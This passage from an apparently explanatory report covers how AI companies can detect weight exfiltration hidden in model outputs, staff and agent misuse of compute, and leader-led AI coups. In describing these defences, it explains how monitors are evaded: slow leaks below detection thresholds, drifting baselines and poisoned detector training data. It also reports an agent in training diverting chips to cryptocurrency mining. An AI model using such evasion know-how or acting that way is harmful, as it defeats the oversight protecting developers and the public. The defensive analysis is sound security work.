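In every sequence, the e-process caught the attacker who did not have the seed. If the company in the earlier example re-ran 1,000 responses a day, it would get through 14 in about 20 minutes. At the leak rate in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test, only about a megabyte would have leaked in that time, even if the thief had altered every response.

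Against the attacker who knew the seed, the results depended heavily on the model. The e-process almost always failed to detect the leak on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models. Between 1.6 and 1.8 percent of their tokens differed in honest re-runs, compared with about 0.5 percent for the other two models. More of those differences also occurred where the top candidates were not close, which raised q and made the leak harder to detect. The researchers acknowledge that four models are too few to establish that the mixture-of-experts design caused the failures.

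The undetected leaks were slow, at a few hundredths of a bit per token or less. At the fastest rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a company that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of responses a day would lose about one gigabyte of hidden data daily, so leaking a one-terabyte checkpoint would take nearly three years. The tests stopped at 250 responses. Longer monitoring would help only if the leak pushed mismatches above q.

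The researchers ran the same test on the earlier three-class rule, with an alarm at the first dangerous token. When the attacker lacked the seed, the rule flagged none of the leaking sequences and all of the honest ones. The attacker chose only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the rule classed as suspicious at worst. Honest noise sometimes led to a lower-ranked token, which the rule classed as dangerous. When the attacker knew the seed, the rule flagged 63 to 100 percent of the leaking sequences but also at least 98 percent of the honest ones, so the company could not use an alarm to identify a leak.

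This is a harsh test of the earlier scheme, which never recommended raising an alarm over a single dangerous token. A rule that also counted suspicious tokens might have done better. But the result does help settle the false-alarm rate. Since all 1,000 honest sequences raised an alarm, at least seven of the 250 honest responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B probably contained a dangerous token. Seven out of about 70,000 tokens is 0.01 percent, so "about 0.01 percent" describes the rate better than "less than 0.01 percent".

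The e-process raised no alarms on honest sequences. This is consistent with the 1 percent bound but adds little support for it, because all the sequences for each model came from the same 250 responses. The bound is derived mathematically, so it depends on the assumptions used in the derivation.

### What the company has to trust

Both methods assume that the thief doesn't control the verifier. If the same engineer administers the inference servers and the verifier, a clean result is weak evidence that no weights leaked. The verifier handles few responses and doesn't need to be fast, so a separate team can run it on an isolated machine. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, which the company has to protect like any other copy.

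The log has to contain every response exactly as the server sent it. A response missing from the log can't be sampled. Comparing the servers' token counts with the gateway's log, as in the check for unapproved use of a model, would help reveal missing entries, as long as nobody can alter the counts. The company also has to protect the log from later changes.

The gap between the two attackers shows that seeds need protection too. A trusted machine can generate them and keep them hidden from the part of the server that a thief might control. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the better-informed attacker because they do not assume that this protection would survive a complete takeover of the server.

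The 1 percent bound also holds only if the mix of requests, the model, the chips and the software stay as they were when the company measured q, and if the server was uncompromised at the time. A new group of customers or a software update can change the number of honest mismatches, so staff would have to measure q again. The published tests handled one request at a time, but a busy server handles many together, which is a major source of honest variation. A company therefore needs measurements from its own servers under normal load.

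In the tests, the leak began with the first response. An e-process that has run on months of honest traffic would react more slowly, because λ depends on the average over all earlier responses. Suppose q is 10 percent and 5 percent of the first 10,000 responses contained telling mismatches. Even if every later response contained one, it would take about 560 of them for the average to exceed q and the evidence to begin rising. The company can avoid this by restarting the process regularly, but each restart adds a false-alarm risk of at most 1 percent. Monthly restarts could bring the total to 12 percent a year.

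Even when all the assumptions hold, small secrets can leak. A 256-bit encryption key is about 30 billion times smaller than a one-terabyte checkpoint, so a leak too slow to threaten the weights could still carry the key to an encrypted copy of them. Passwords and users' private requests are also small enough to leak this way. A company can reduce this risk by keeping keys and passwords off its inference servers, but the servers have to read users' requests to answer them.

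## Monitoring staff behaviour and the problem of false alarms

Behavioural monitoring starts from what staff do, whereas the checks described so far start from chips, files or network traffic. It relies on the assumptions that someone who diverts compute or copies weights will probably behave unusually, even if they have permission for every step, and that software can detect this in the records of everyday work.

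### From raw logs to an analyst's list

The company records logins, file reads, outgoing transfers and jobs submitted to the cluster. Software uses these records to work out a baseline of normal activity for each person and for each group of people with similar roles. It then scores new activity by how far it departs from the baselines, and analysts investigate the activity with the highest scores.

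Monitoring software can compare an employee's activity with her own past or with her colleagues' activity, and the two baselines can give different results. In the week of a model's release, 40 engineers might each read ten times as many files as usual. All 40 would look suspicious compared with their own past, but not compared with each other. A researcher who has read far more files than her colleagues for years would look suspicious compared with them, but not compared with her own past.

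*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used on its own staff since 2018. The detector represents each document, database table or internal website by the people who have used it before, and each employee by the people they meet, review code with and report to. If the two sets of people have little in common, it gives the access a high suspicion score. Google had too few real thefts to train on, so it made artificial examples by pairing one employee's access with another employee's work contacts, and trained a neural network to tell these from real pairs.

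In theory, ranking accesses by this score is the same as ranking them by a quantity called lift, with the lowest lift the most suspicious:

**Lift = share of similar employees' accesses that go to this file ÷ share of all employees' accesses that go to it**

Suppose a checkpoint store receives 0.1 percent of all accesses at a company. If it receives 2 percent of the training team's accesses, that team's lift is 20. If it receives 0.001 percent of the payroll team's accesses, their lift is 0.01. Suspicion therefore depends on whether the person opening a file resembles its usual readers, rather than on how few people open it.

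Google's analysts would have to do thousands of audits a day if they checked single accesses, so Facade also ranks people. It groups each person's actions over seven days into clusters of similar actions, then adds up the highest score from each cluster. If every action scores 0.6, three hundred reads of one file count as 0.6 in total, while three quite different actions count as 1.8. This keeps people from looking dangerous just because they opened a web page that generates hundreds of log entries.

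### Signs of abrupt and protracted misuse

| Record | Sign of abrupt diversion | Sign of protracted diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | First ever login to a storage machine, at night | A few late sessions a week for months |
| File reads | Many times the person's usual volume in a day | Repeated reads slightly outside the person's project |
| Transfers | One very large transfer, especially near a resignation | Small transfers to the same unapproved address |
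| Job submissions | One job far larger than any the person has run | Many small jobs that overrun their declared size |

Abrupt copying is easiest to spot by comparing a person's activity with their own past behaviour. The amount copied is the clearest sign, but timing also helps because many known thieves took material in their last month at work.

As in the compute ledger, a slow change can go unnoticed if the baseline moves with it. Suppose a company flags anyone who reads over 50 percent more files in a month than they averaged over the previous three. Someone whose reading grows by 10 percent a month is always about 21 percent above that average, so they are never flagged, even though after a year they are reading three times as many files. The same limit would flag them in the fifth month if the baseline were fixed at the start of the year.

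Facade's method of adding up scores has a similar weakness, because repeats of a similar action add almost nothing. Someone who makes the same small exception every day scores little more than someone who made it once. A company that uses such a detector also needs its access and egress records to include running totals of files read and data sent.

If the training data includes past misuse, the detector can also learn to treat it as normal. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by copying the events of a simulated attack into Facade's training data and labelling them as ordinary work. With up to four copies, analysts could still have found some of the attack by auditing one event in 100,000. With 256 copies, the detector did worse than chance. A model trained on year-old data performed about as well as a recent one where it mattered, so a company can keep recent misuse out of the model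 by retraining rarely. But the list of people who have used each file still updates, so someone who repeatedly opens a file gradually comes to look like a regular reader.

### Two malicious insiders among 5,000 staff

Consider a company with 5,000 staff, two of them malicious in a given year. Its detector flags 90 percent of malicious people and, over the year, 1 percent of honest ones. It will flag 1.8 malicious people on average and about 50 honest ones:

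**Share of alarms that are real = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 50) = 3.5 percent**

About 28 of these alarms will flag an honest employee for every one that flags a thief. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would increase the share of alarms that are real to only 3.8 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent a year would increase it to 26 percent.

Even 1 percent a year is a hard target to meet. A detector that scores everyone on each of 250 working days would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.004 percent per person per day to meet it. At 1 percent a day, it would flag 50 honest people every working day. Scoring single events instead of people makes the problem worse. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company that logs 10 million events a day, where a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 alerts daily.

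A second signal can change these figures greatly, depending on how the company combines it with the first. The table assumes that the second signal is as good as the first and, except in the last row, that their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Malicious staff flagged | Honest staff flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Either of two signals | 1.98 | 99 | 2% |
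| Both signals | 1.62 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Both signals, when 30% of honest staff flagged by the first also trigger the second | 1.62 | 15 | 10% |

Before any alarm, the odds that a given employee is malicious are 2 to 4,998, or about 1 to 2,500. Each alarm multiplies those odds by the signal's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which here is 90 percent ÷ 1 percent, or 90. After one alarm the odds are about 1 to 28, and after two they are a little over 3 to 1. Requiring both alarms lowers the detection rate from 90 to 81 percent.

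In practice, signals are seldom independent. An engineer called in at night to repair a storage server logs in at an odd hour, opens unfamiliar files and moves a lot of data, so one innocent cause sets off three alarms. Signals from different kinds of record are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. For example, a repair ticket should explain the engineer's high behavioural score, but it may not explain a read that the storage system recorded without a matching access grant.

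### The PRODIGAL trial

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded one of the few trials on real staff. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues tested a system called PRODIGAL on records of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company (*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, 2013). Monitoring software logged roughly 1,000 actions per person per day, including emails, file copies, printing and web browsing. A separate team led by CERT wrote scenarios based on real cases and added matching actions to some employees' records. The researchers learned which records had been altered only after producing their results.

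The inserted activity for October 2012 covered six people and 44 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). One detector, which compared each day with the same person's other days, achieved an AUC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen inserted day had a 97.9% chance of ranking as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. But there were about 150,000 user-days that month, so an inserted day would still rank below about 3,000 ordinary ones on average. Only two of the detector's 100 most suspicious days were inserted.

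Another detector was designed to find a leader who recruits colleagues to steal company secrets. Its AUC on the September data was only 0.806, but 12 of the 100 days it ranked highest were inserted. September had about twice as many inserted days, which explains only part of the difference. For a team with time to review 100 cases a month, the detector with the lower AUC was more useful.

Young, Memory and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, extended the trial to eight months and 27 inserted cases. They averaged the scores of several dissimilar detectors, because nobody can know in advance which will work best on the next theft. They report that the combination came within 5 percent of the best single detector, but in their monthly figures it did so in six of the eight months, and the gap was about 9 percent in the other two. Goldberg, Young and colleagues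 (2017), in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, repeat the 5 percent claim for 16 months of data and say they were preparing to hand the system over to operational users.

PRODIGAL's best results were on fairly abrupt theft. In two of the October cases, groups of three colleagues stole company material, and a five-day surge in file activity exposed them. With the detector that turned out to be best, an analyst would have reached the first sign of theft after reviewing 13 user-days in one case and 17 in the other. No inserted case lasted longer than a month. Young and colleagues cite CERT's finding that two thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month, so the trial did not imitate the remaining third. They also warn that insiders who adopt malicious habits gradually can create a baseline that looks normal.

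### Google's test with 15 volunteers

The test of Facade was closer to the problem an AI company faces. Fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their usual area of work. One of the four goals they could choose was to find next-generation AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. With ten audits a day, investigators using Facade's ranking would have found three or four of the fifteen.

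Ten audits a day add up to 3,650 a year, equal to 3.65 percent of a workforce of 100,000. The 1 percent in the worked example also covers a whole year, so it should be compared with this figure rather than with the daily rate of less than 0.01 percent. At the same annual rate, a company with 5,000 staff would carry out about 180 audits a year. If these caught the same share of the two malicious insiders, the company would find one real case in roughly 400 audits. This may still be worthwhile, given the value of the weights, but most of the work would be clearing honest people.

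The test also favoured the detector, because the volunteers were instructed to look outside their normal work. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade's main limitation is that it cannot detect malicious actions that look like a person's everyday ones, such as a rogue employee opening sensitive files relevant to their own job. The same limitation applies to a researcher who copies a checkpoint she helped to train.

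Facade was already in use during Linwei Ding's uploads, but there is no public account of whether it raised an alarm. If the documents he took were close to his own work, Facade was not designed to flag him for reading them.

### Why high scores on the CERT data may not carry over

Few companies will publish their employees' activity, so most researchers use the CERT datasets, which simulate the logs of an invented organisation. Version 4.2 has 1,000 users, of whom 70 are malicious insiders, according to *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021). That rate of 7 percent is 175 times the rate in the worked example, where the company has two malicious insiders. The same detector, which catches 90 percent of malicious users and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, would flag 63 malicious users and nine honest ones in this dataset. A researcher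 could report that 87 percent of its alarms were real, but at the company in the example only 3.5 percent would be.

The simulated staff are also too predictable. Honest behaviour in the CERT data is sampled at random from assumed probabilities, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that this cannot reproduce the variety they see at Google. False-alarm rates measured on the data may therefore be too low. *Chimera* (2025) adds that such datasets commonly omit network traffic and system-call logs (records of what programs ask the operating system to do). An AI company would also need records of job submissions and reads of model weights, which these datasets lack.

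The Chimera project built a more varied simulation with language models playing the staff. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, reports that existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on it, compared with 0.99 on the CERT data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of threats detected, and 1 is perfect. Both datasets are artificial, so the drop shows that scores depend on the simulation, but it doesn't show how well the detectors would work in a real company.

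Results on the CERT data are hard to compare because some researchers count people, others count days or short runs of events, and they use different versions of the data. For these reasons, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) does not compare its scores directly with a rival's.

### Language models as log readers

Language models can read many kinds of log without training on past thefts, which is useful because there are so few examples. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, used two models. The first read ten events at a time and gave them 17 risk scores, for things such as activity after hours, use of portable drives and actions that didn't fit the person's job. The second read these scores in order and labelled each group of events benign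 or malicious. On version 5.2 of the CERT data, the best configuration's F1 score was 11.4 percentage points higher than that of the previous best method based on language models.

Alghamdi and colleagues' test set contained 4,410 malicious groups of events and 5,161 benign ones, so nearly half were malicious. All came from the 99 malicious users, and the test set excluded the other 1,901 simulated employees, who would supply almost all the false alarms in practice. The researchers acknowledge that their precision does not reflect the full dataset's base rate.

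The test also favoured abrupt misuse. It included only each user's largest burst of malicious activity and the benign events around it. Any user history given to the first model for comparison came from the previous 500 groups of events. At the average rate in the data, that is only about a week of activity, too short to reveal a drift over months.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) describes an earlier test with a more realistic mix, in which four of 385 artificial log entries were threats. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both now old models, found all four. But Sonnet also flagged about 10 percent of the ordinary entries and GPT-4o about 44 percent, so only 9 percent of Sonnet's alarms and 2 percent of GPT-4o's were real. Four threats are too few to measure a detection rate, and Sonnet may have had an advantage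 because it had also written the entries.

Flynt tested ten models, some of them newer, on 51 days of records from a simulated company. Most of the models wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees before any misuse had begun, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 of them. Even one in 48 is a false alarm rate of 2.1 percent in less than two months, which is more than the worked example allows in a year.

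The simulated staff included Jax, a malicious insider who tricked a colleague, Chris, over the phone and then logged in to Chris's account. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him because the strange session came from an unfamiliar device and a home address while Chris was working normally on his own device. With only three insiders and one such victim, the test was too small to rank the models reliably, but it does show that a model can detect an attack and still suspect the victim.

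Flynt's test also shows a drawback of requiring two signals. A third insider, Jordan, carelessly left a password in some code and did nothing else unusual. A rule requiring a second signal would never have flagged him, so Flynt added a separate scan for single events that are serious by themselves. For an AI company, a complete checkpoint leaving the network is one such event.

A language model might be more useful for reviewing alarms than for raising them. If it dismissed 90 percent of the 50 false alarms in the worked example and kept 90 percent of the real ones, about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be real. This would require the model to make different mistakes from the first detector, and no study covered here measured it on real staff.

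### AI agents working under staff accounts

Behavioural baselines assume that one person is behind each account. This no longer holds when employees delegate work to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. For 5,000 staff, that would be six agents per person. Even if each agent performed only as many logged actions as a person, agents would account for six sevenths of the logged activity.

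Agents work at night, run in parallel and read files much faster than people. If they use staff accounts, their normal work looks like abrupt copying, and the company has to either accept constant alarms or set a much higher limit for triggering them. With the higher limit, an employee may be able to copy a large amount by hand without triggering an alarm. The reasoning used to clear Chris also becomes weaker, since two simultaneous sessions from different machines may just mean that an agent is working.

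AI agents also make it harder to tell who was responsible for an action. If the log shows that an engineer's account read a checkpoint, she may have done it herself, told an agent to do it, or started an agent that did it without her knowledge. The last possibility is plausible, since the Alibaba-affiliated team reported that an agent in training diverted chips to cryptocurrency mining.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo written for the US government, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should treat misaligned AI agents as a source of insider risk. An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Most existing insider-threat rules define an insider as a person, so programmes based on them may not cover AI models. The memo recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously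 and limiting the harm they can do if both measures fail. Its examples of misbehaviour come largely from research settings, and they caution that models may not act the same way in use. The memo does not measure how well monitoring would detect such behaviour.

AI agents differ from human staff in ways that matter for detection, even though the risk from AI models has been called "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by staff. An agent has no resignation date, and Facade cannot build a peer group for it because agents have no meetings, managers or code-review partners in the usual sense. Kantchelian and colleagues leave open how Facade should describe agents instead. But a company can record every command an agent issues and the task it received, which it could hardly do with a person.

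The most useful step is to give each agent its own identity. The log should record which person or program started the agent, for what task, and when its permission expires. The company can then compare the agent with others doing the same kind of task and keep its activity out of the employee's own baseline. For example, an agent assigned to fix a web page has no reason to read a checkpoint, even if agents normally read a lot of data. An identity doesn't show whether the employee gave the agent a dishonest task, so someone still has to compare the task with approved work.

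### What monitoring costs the people it watches

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent a year, an honest employee who stays for ten years has nearly a 10 percent chance of coming under suspicion at least once. An investigation can expose private messages, health problems or a search for another job, and it may damage a career even if it finds nothing. Staff who know this may resent the monitoring and talk less freely, including to the security team. That could make diversion harder to detect, because colleagues' tips expose more workplace fraud than any other method.

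The law restricts some monitoring. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation limits the personal data an employer may collect to what it needs for a stated purpose. In Germany, an elected works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees. A company with offices in several countries may therefore be unable to use the same system everywhere, and it should know where this leaves gaps in its coverage.

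Monitoring may also deter people from reporting wrongdoing. An employee who gathers evidence of a safety problem for a regulator may read files outside her own project, work late and criticise her employer. Detectors commonly treat all of these as warning signs. PRODIGAL, for example, included a detector for hostile messages. In Flynt's simulation, an employee called Tasha writes passive-aggressive messages, reads other departments' work tickets and logs in at odd hours. She takes no data, yet the scoring counts a model as correct when it flags her.

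One way to reduce false alarms is to check records of the company's weights, chips and outgoing data first, and to examine someone's behaviour only when those records show something unexplained. Monitoring fewer people also raises the share of alarms that are real. If 200 of the 5,000 staff can reach the weights, and one of the two malicious insiders is among them, monitoring only those 200 produces about two false alarms a year and 0.9 real ones, so 31 percent of alarms are real. This monitoring misses the other insider, which is acceptable only if the asset records would reveal an attempt to reach the weights without permission.

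Companies can also collect less data about their staff. Google's Facade system uses records of who opened what, not the contents, and excludes private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing. Google explains the method to its staff and checks whether certain categories of employee appear too often in the results. This account comes from Google itself, and Kantchelian and colleagues do not report what employees thought of these practices.

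Monitoring that ignored the tone of messages would pose much less of a threat to critics, and it might detect almost as many thieves. Flynt's most dangerous insider, Jax, hid his feelings behind neutral messages, and two of the ten models missed this while recognising Tasha's sarcasm. The simulation was designed to make Jax behave this way, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that real thieves do the same.

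Pseudonymous review protects people whom the detector flags wrongly. Analysts see codes instead of names, and a separate office holds the list matching the two. The PRODIGAL researchers worked with scrambled user identities throughout, so ranking suspicious activity does not require names. In the worked example, the office would identify about two people a year if it named only those flagged again by a second, independent check on the coded cases, compared with 52 if it named everyone after the first alarm. The protection is weaker in a small team, where a job title and a list of files may reveal who someone is, and it ends when an analyst needs to ask the person for an explanation.

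Whistleblowers need a further safeguard, because even a correct identification may harm them. The company can keep contacts with regulators, lawyers and its own reporting channel out of the behavioural data, and require someone outside the employee's management chain to approve each identification. A thief could claim to be a whistleblower, but copying an entire checkpoint would be hard to justify as gathering evidence of wrongdoing. Cases involving documents are harder to judge, because the same few files could be useful to a regulator or a competitor.

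## Auditing the records and the people who control them

Most of the checks described so far compare one record with another, so they fail if the same person can change both. A cluster administrator may be able to edit both the scheduler's database and the system logs. A security officer may approve requests to read the weights, including their own, and decide which alarms to investigate. An executive may have no access to either system but can approve a project. Using 2,000 chips on that project then no longer counts as diversion under the company's own rules.

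At Luch, Leonid Smirnov both weighed the uranium and recorded the weight in the accounts, so no colleague could notice a false figure. The oldest remedy is to involve a second person.

### Dividing the power to act, approve and record

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both perform an act and approve or record it. An AI company could divide its most sensitive tasks like this:

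| Task | Who acts | Who approves | Who checks the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a very large job | Researcher | Project lead | Finance staff |
| Reading a checkpoint | Researcher | Someone from another team | Security staff who can't read the weights |
| Taking a machine out of service | Cluster administrator | Shift supervisor | Building staff who read the power meters |
| Changing what the logs record | Security engineer | Head of another department | Internal auditors |
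| Adding to the list of approved projects | Executive | Committee of the board | Internal auditors |

The last row is easy to overlook. If one executive can add projects to the approved list without anyone else's agreement, every check of work against that list depends on that executive's honesty.

The division helps less when it is easier to recruit a partner. The "ambitious leader" in CERT's cases recruits colleagues who have the access he lacks. If such a leader found an accomplice one time in 20, requiring a second person would stop 95 percent of these thefts. That is useful, but far less protection than we would estimate by assuming people were paired at random. In the company with two malicious insiders among 5,000 staff, a random pair would both be malicious about once in 12.5 million pairings.

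Assigning approvers at random makes collusion harder. If each request goes to one of 20 approvers, a thief who has recruited one of them will reach that accomplice, on average, only once in 20 requests. Anyone the thief tries to recruit may also report the attempt.

A manager who supervises both the person who takes an action and the person who approves it can pressure both, so whoever checks the record should report to a different executive. When a storage server fails at three in the morning, an engineer may use an emergency account that needs no approval. Someone from another team should review every use of that account the next day and compare what the engineer did with the fault that justified using it.

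The same principle applies to equipment, which can be monitored with meters outside the administrators' control, such as rack power meters run by the building staff. An administrator who hid busy chips by listing them as broken would also have to get the power readings changed. But the readings show only that the chips were working, so they don't expose a private job run under an approved name.

### Logs that reveal changes

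An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter or delete old ones. Software usually enforces this rule, and an administrator with full control of the machine may be able to switch it off. Linking the entries with cryptographic hashes makes later changes detectable:

**H_n = hash(entry n, H_(n−1))**

The software stores a code with each log entry, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. Suppose entry 5,000 records that an account read 200 checkpoint files, and someone changes 200 to 2. The entry no longer matches its code. If the person replaces that code, the next one is wrong, because the software calculated it from the old code. To hide the change in a log of 10,000 entries, the person has to replace every code from entry 5,000 to entry 10,000.

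Someone who controls the machine can do this almost instantly. The company therefore has to regularly give the latest code to someone the administrator cannot influence, such as an outside auditor. The code is a few dozen bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the entries. Once the auditor holds H_10000, any change to the first 10,000 entries will produce a code that doesn't match the auditor's copy.

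Entries made since the last deposit can still be rewritten undetected. If a company logs 10 million events a day and deposits a code every hour, up to about 417,000 entries are exposed. With a deposit every minute, the number falls to about 7,000. A mismatch shows only that the log has changed, so the company needs a second copy of the log to find which entry changed.

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. If an administrator runs 1,800 hours of hardware tests but records 2,400 hours, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the system made an automatic entry every minute, missing entries would show that logging had stopped, but finding a single missing event requires an independent record of the same activity.

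Digital signatures provide similar protection for data in transit. A program that holds a secret key adds a code to each message, and the recipient can use the code to detect any later change to the message. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it signs all its internal token traffic, a step in building a prototype that checks whether responses came from a particular set of weights. The signing had already caught one very rare, harmless fault. Whoever controls the key can still sign false data, so control of the key also requires separation of duties.

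### Sampling the records

Checking the true purpose of a job takes time, so auditors examine a sample. Suppose 20 of a month's 10,000 job records are false and the auditor picks 500 at random. Each false record has a 5 percent chance of selection, so the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

**1 − (1 − 500 ÷ 10,000)^20 = 1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent**

A sample of about 1,390 records would raise this to 95 percent. If an insider has hidden an abrupt diversion in one false record, the sample of 500 has only a 5 percent chance of including it.

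Sampling by size solves that problem. Suppose the 10,000 jobs used 6.48 million accelerator-hours, which is 30 days at the 216,000 hours charged in the earlier ledger. The auditor lists the hours job by job, picks a random hour among the first 12,960, and checks the jobs that contain that hour and every 12,960th hour after it. A false job of 48,000 hours is longer than the interval between selected hours, so the auditor is certain to pick it. But twenty false jobs of 60 hours each total only 1,200 hours, and the chance of picking any of them is about 9 percent, compared with 64 percent for the purely random sample.

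The auditor can split the 500 checks equally between the two methods. The large job is still certain to be checked, and the chance of checking at least one of the 20 small ones is a little over 40 percent. Repeating the audit helps detect prolonged diversion. If the insider adds 20 more false records every month, the chance of checking at least one rises to about 96 percent after six monthly audits.

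These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 80 percent of them, the 64 percent falls to 56 percent. The job sizes also have to come from a record that the insider can't change, because a diverted job of 5,000 hours entered as 60 hours will be treated as small.

An audit that samples jobs from the scheduler's list can't catch work that never appeared on it. Auditors therefore also need to pick busy chips from the power or activity readings and ask for the job record for each one. An audit that began with the register would have missed the thefts at the European bank where employees took servers before anyone registered them.

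The auditor should choose the sample after the month's records have closed and keep the selection secret until collecting the evidence. An administrator who knows which 500 jobs the auditor will examine can prepare an explanation for each.

### Planted diversions

Sampling may find no diversion because none occurred, so a clean result doesn't show that a company's checks work. To measure how well they work, the company can have a trusted team carry out harmless diversions and count how many the checks detect.

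If a company detects 30 out of 30 diversions, it can say with 95 percent confidence only that its miss rate for diversions of that kind is below 9.5 percent. A company that missed 9.5 percent of them on average would still detect all 30 about one time in 20, because 0.905^30 is 0.05.

| Result | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 detected out of 15 | 18% |
| 30 detected out of 30 | 9.5% |
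| 29 detected out of 30 | 15% |
| 59 detected out of 59 | 5% |
| 299 detected out of 299 | 1% |

The result applies only to diversions like those in the test. A test using 30 large unauthorised jobs can't show how the company would handle a few chips taken every night. If the company splits the 30 tests equally between the two patterns, the first row of the table applies to each. Tests of the slower pattern also take weeks. Several can run at once, as long as they don't all add to the same running total, because together they could trigger an alarm that none would have triggered alone.

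A realistic test programme has to include people with powerful access. With the auditors' permission, an administrator could overstate the hours spent on hardware tests, or a security officer could approve their own request to read a dummy checkpoint. The staff who check those records must not know about the test. The measured miss rate is probably still too low, because the testers may not think of everything a determined insider would.

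Before each test, the team should write down the date, the accounts and the machines it will use, and leave a sealed copy with someone outside the security department. When an alarm goes off, investigators can check the list to see whether it was a test. Without the list, a thief could claim to have been running a test, as did the researcher who mined bitcoin on supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation.

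### From alarm to finding

Suppose a power meter shows that six machines with eight accelerators each are running at full load, but an administrator listed them as out of service three weeks ago. Those machines provide 1,152 accelerator-hours a day, or about 24,000 over the three weeks.

The investigators should come from outside the cluster team, because the administrator who made the entry may also manage the logs. To preserve evidence, they first copy the list of running programs and the contents of memory, which are lost when a machine is switched off. They then stop the automatic deletion of logs, copy the relevant ones and record a hash of each copy. A written record of who made each copy and who has held it since helps show later that nobody altered the evidence.

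Next they decide whether to stop the activity or watch it. Another day of diversion uses 1,152 hours of compute, which may be acceptable if it lets them see who logs in. If weights seem to be leaving the network, they should cut the connection at once, because the company can't recall a copy. After finding the recorder, OpenAI chose to watch and installed a camera.

The investigators then work through the possible explanations. Each one makes a prediction about other records.

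| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Stress test after a repair | A repair ticket exists, and the test program is running |
| Another team borrowed the machines | The team has a request dated before the alarm, and results to show |
| The meter is connected to the wrong rack | The chips' own counters show no activity, and a neighbouring rack seems to draw too little power |
| Planted diversion | The machines are on the sealed list |
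| Private use | No project recognises the programs, and the output goes to a personal folder |

The supporting record should be one the suspect couldn't have written. A supplier's receipt for a replacement part is much better evidence than the suspect's own repair ticket, which proves little. Investigators should also test innocent explanations before interviewing anyone, because most alarms involve honest people.

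If private use is the only explanation left, investigators still have to identify who was responsible. The administrator's account may have issued the commands, but a colleague could have used the account, or an AI agent might have acted without the administrator's knowledge. Login locations, door records and camera footage can narrow the possibilities. Investigators should also show the administrator the evidence and hear their response, since there may be an explanation nobody has considered.

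The finding should give separate conclusions about what happened, how much the company lost, who did it and why, because some can be much more certain than others. In Linwei Ding's case, the trade-secret convictions stood but the espionage convictions did not. If none of the explanations fits, the company should record the case as unresolved and keep the evidence, because a later alarm may involve the same account.

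The investigators also have to look for earlier losses. Prosecutors now allege that the recording at OpenAI began weeks earlier than first estimated. Here, the same administrator may have listed other machines as broken in previous months. If the evidence points to the head of security or the chief executive, the investigators need to be able to take it directly to the board.

### When company leaders are the insiders

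Company leaders can divert AI capacity without hiding it from their staff, because they can order the work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group of leaders could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

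They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and carry out cyberattacks.

The third route is a form of internal diversion that would barely show up in compute accounts. At the speeds assumed earlier, a 70-billion-parameter model could process a billion tokens in about 390 accelerator-hours, less than 0.2 percent of one day's capacity on the 10,000-chip cluster. No weights would leave the network either, so the evidence would be in the records of who used which model and for what.

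Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to oversee developers more closely and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. To check for secret loyalties, auditors could combine tests of the model's behaviour with the training records. Re-running sampled segments of the training run would show whether the declared data produced the weights, but auditors would still have to search that data for suspicious examples.

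The danger is arguably speculative. It depends on AI that can replace large numbers of skilled people, and there is no recorded case of a company leader attempting anything like it. But an auditor can't reconstruct logs that nobody kept, so a company that waits for the first case before keeping logs will have no record of how that case began.

Auditors may also depend on the people they audit. If the chief executive chooses the auditors, pays them and decides what they may see, a clean result is weak evidence that nothing was diverted. The board or an outside body could appoint them instead, but a board that owes its position to the same executive has little independence.

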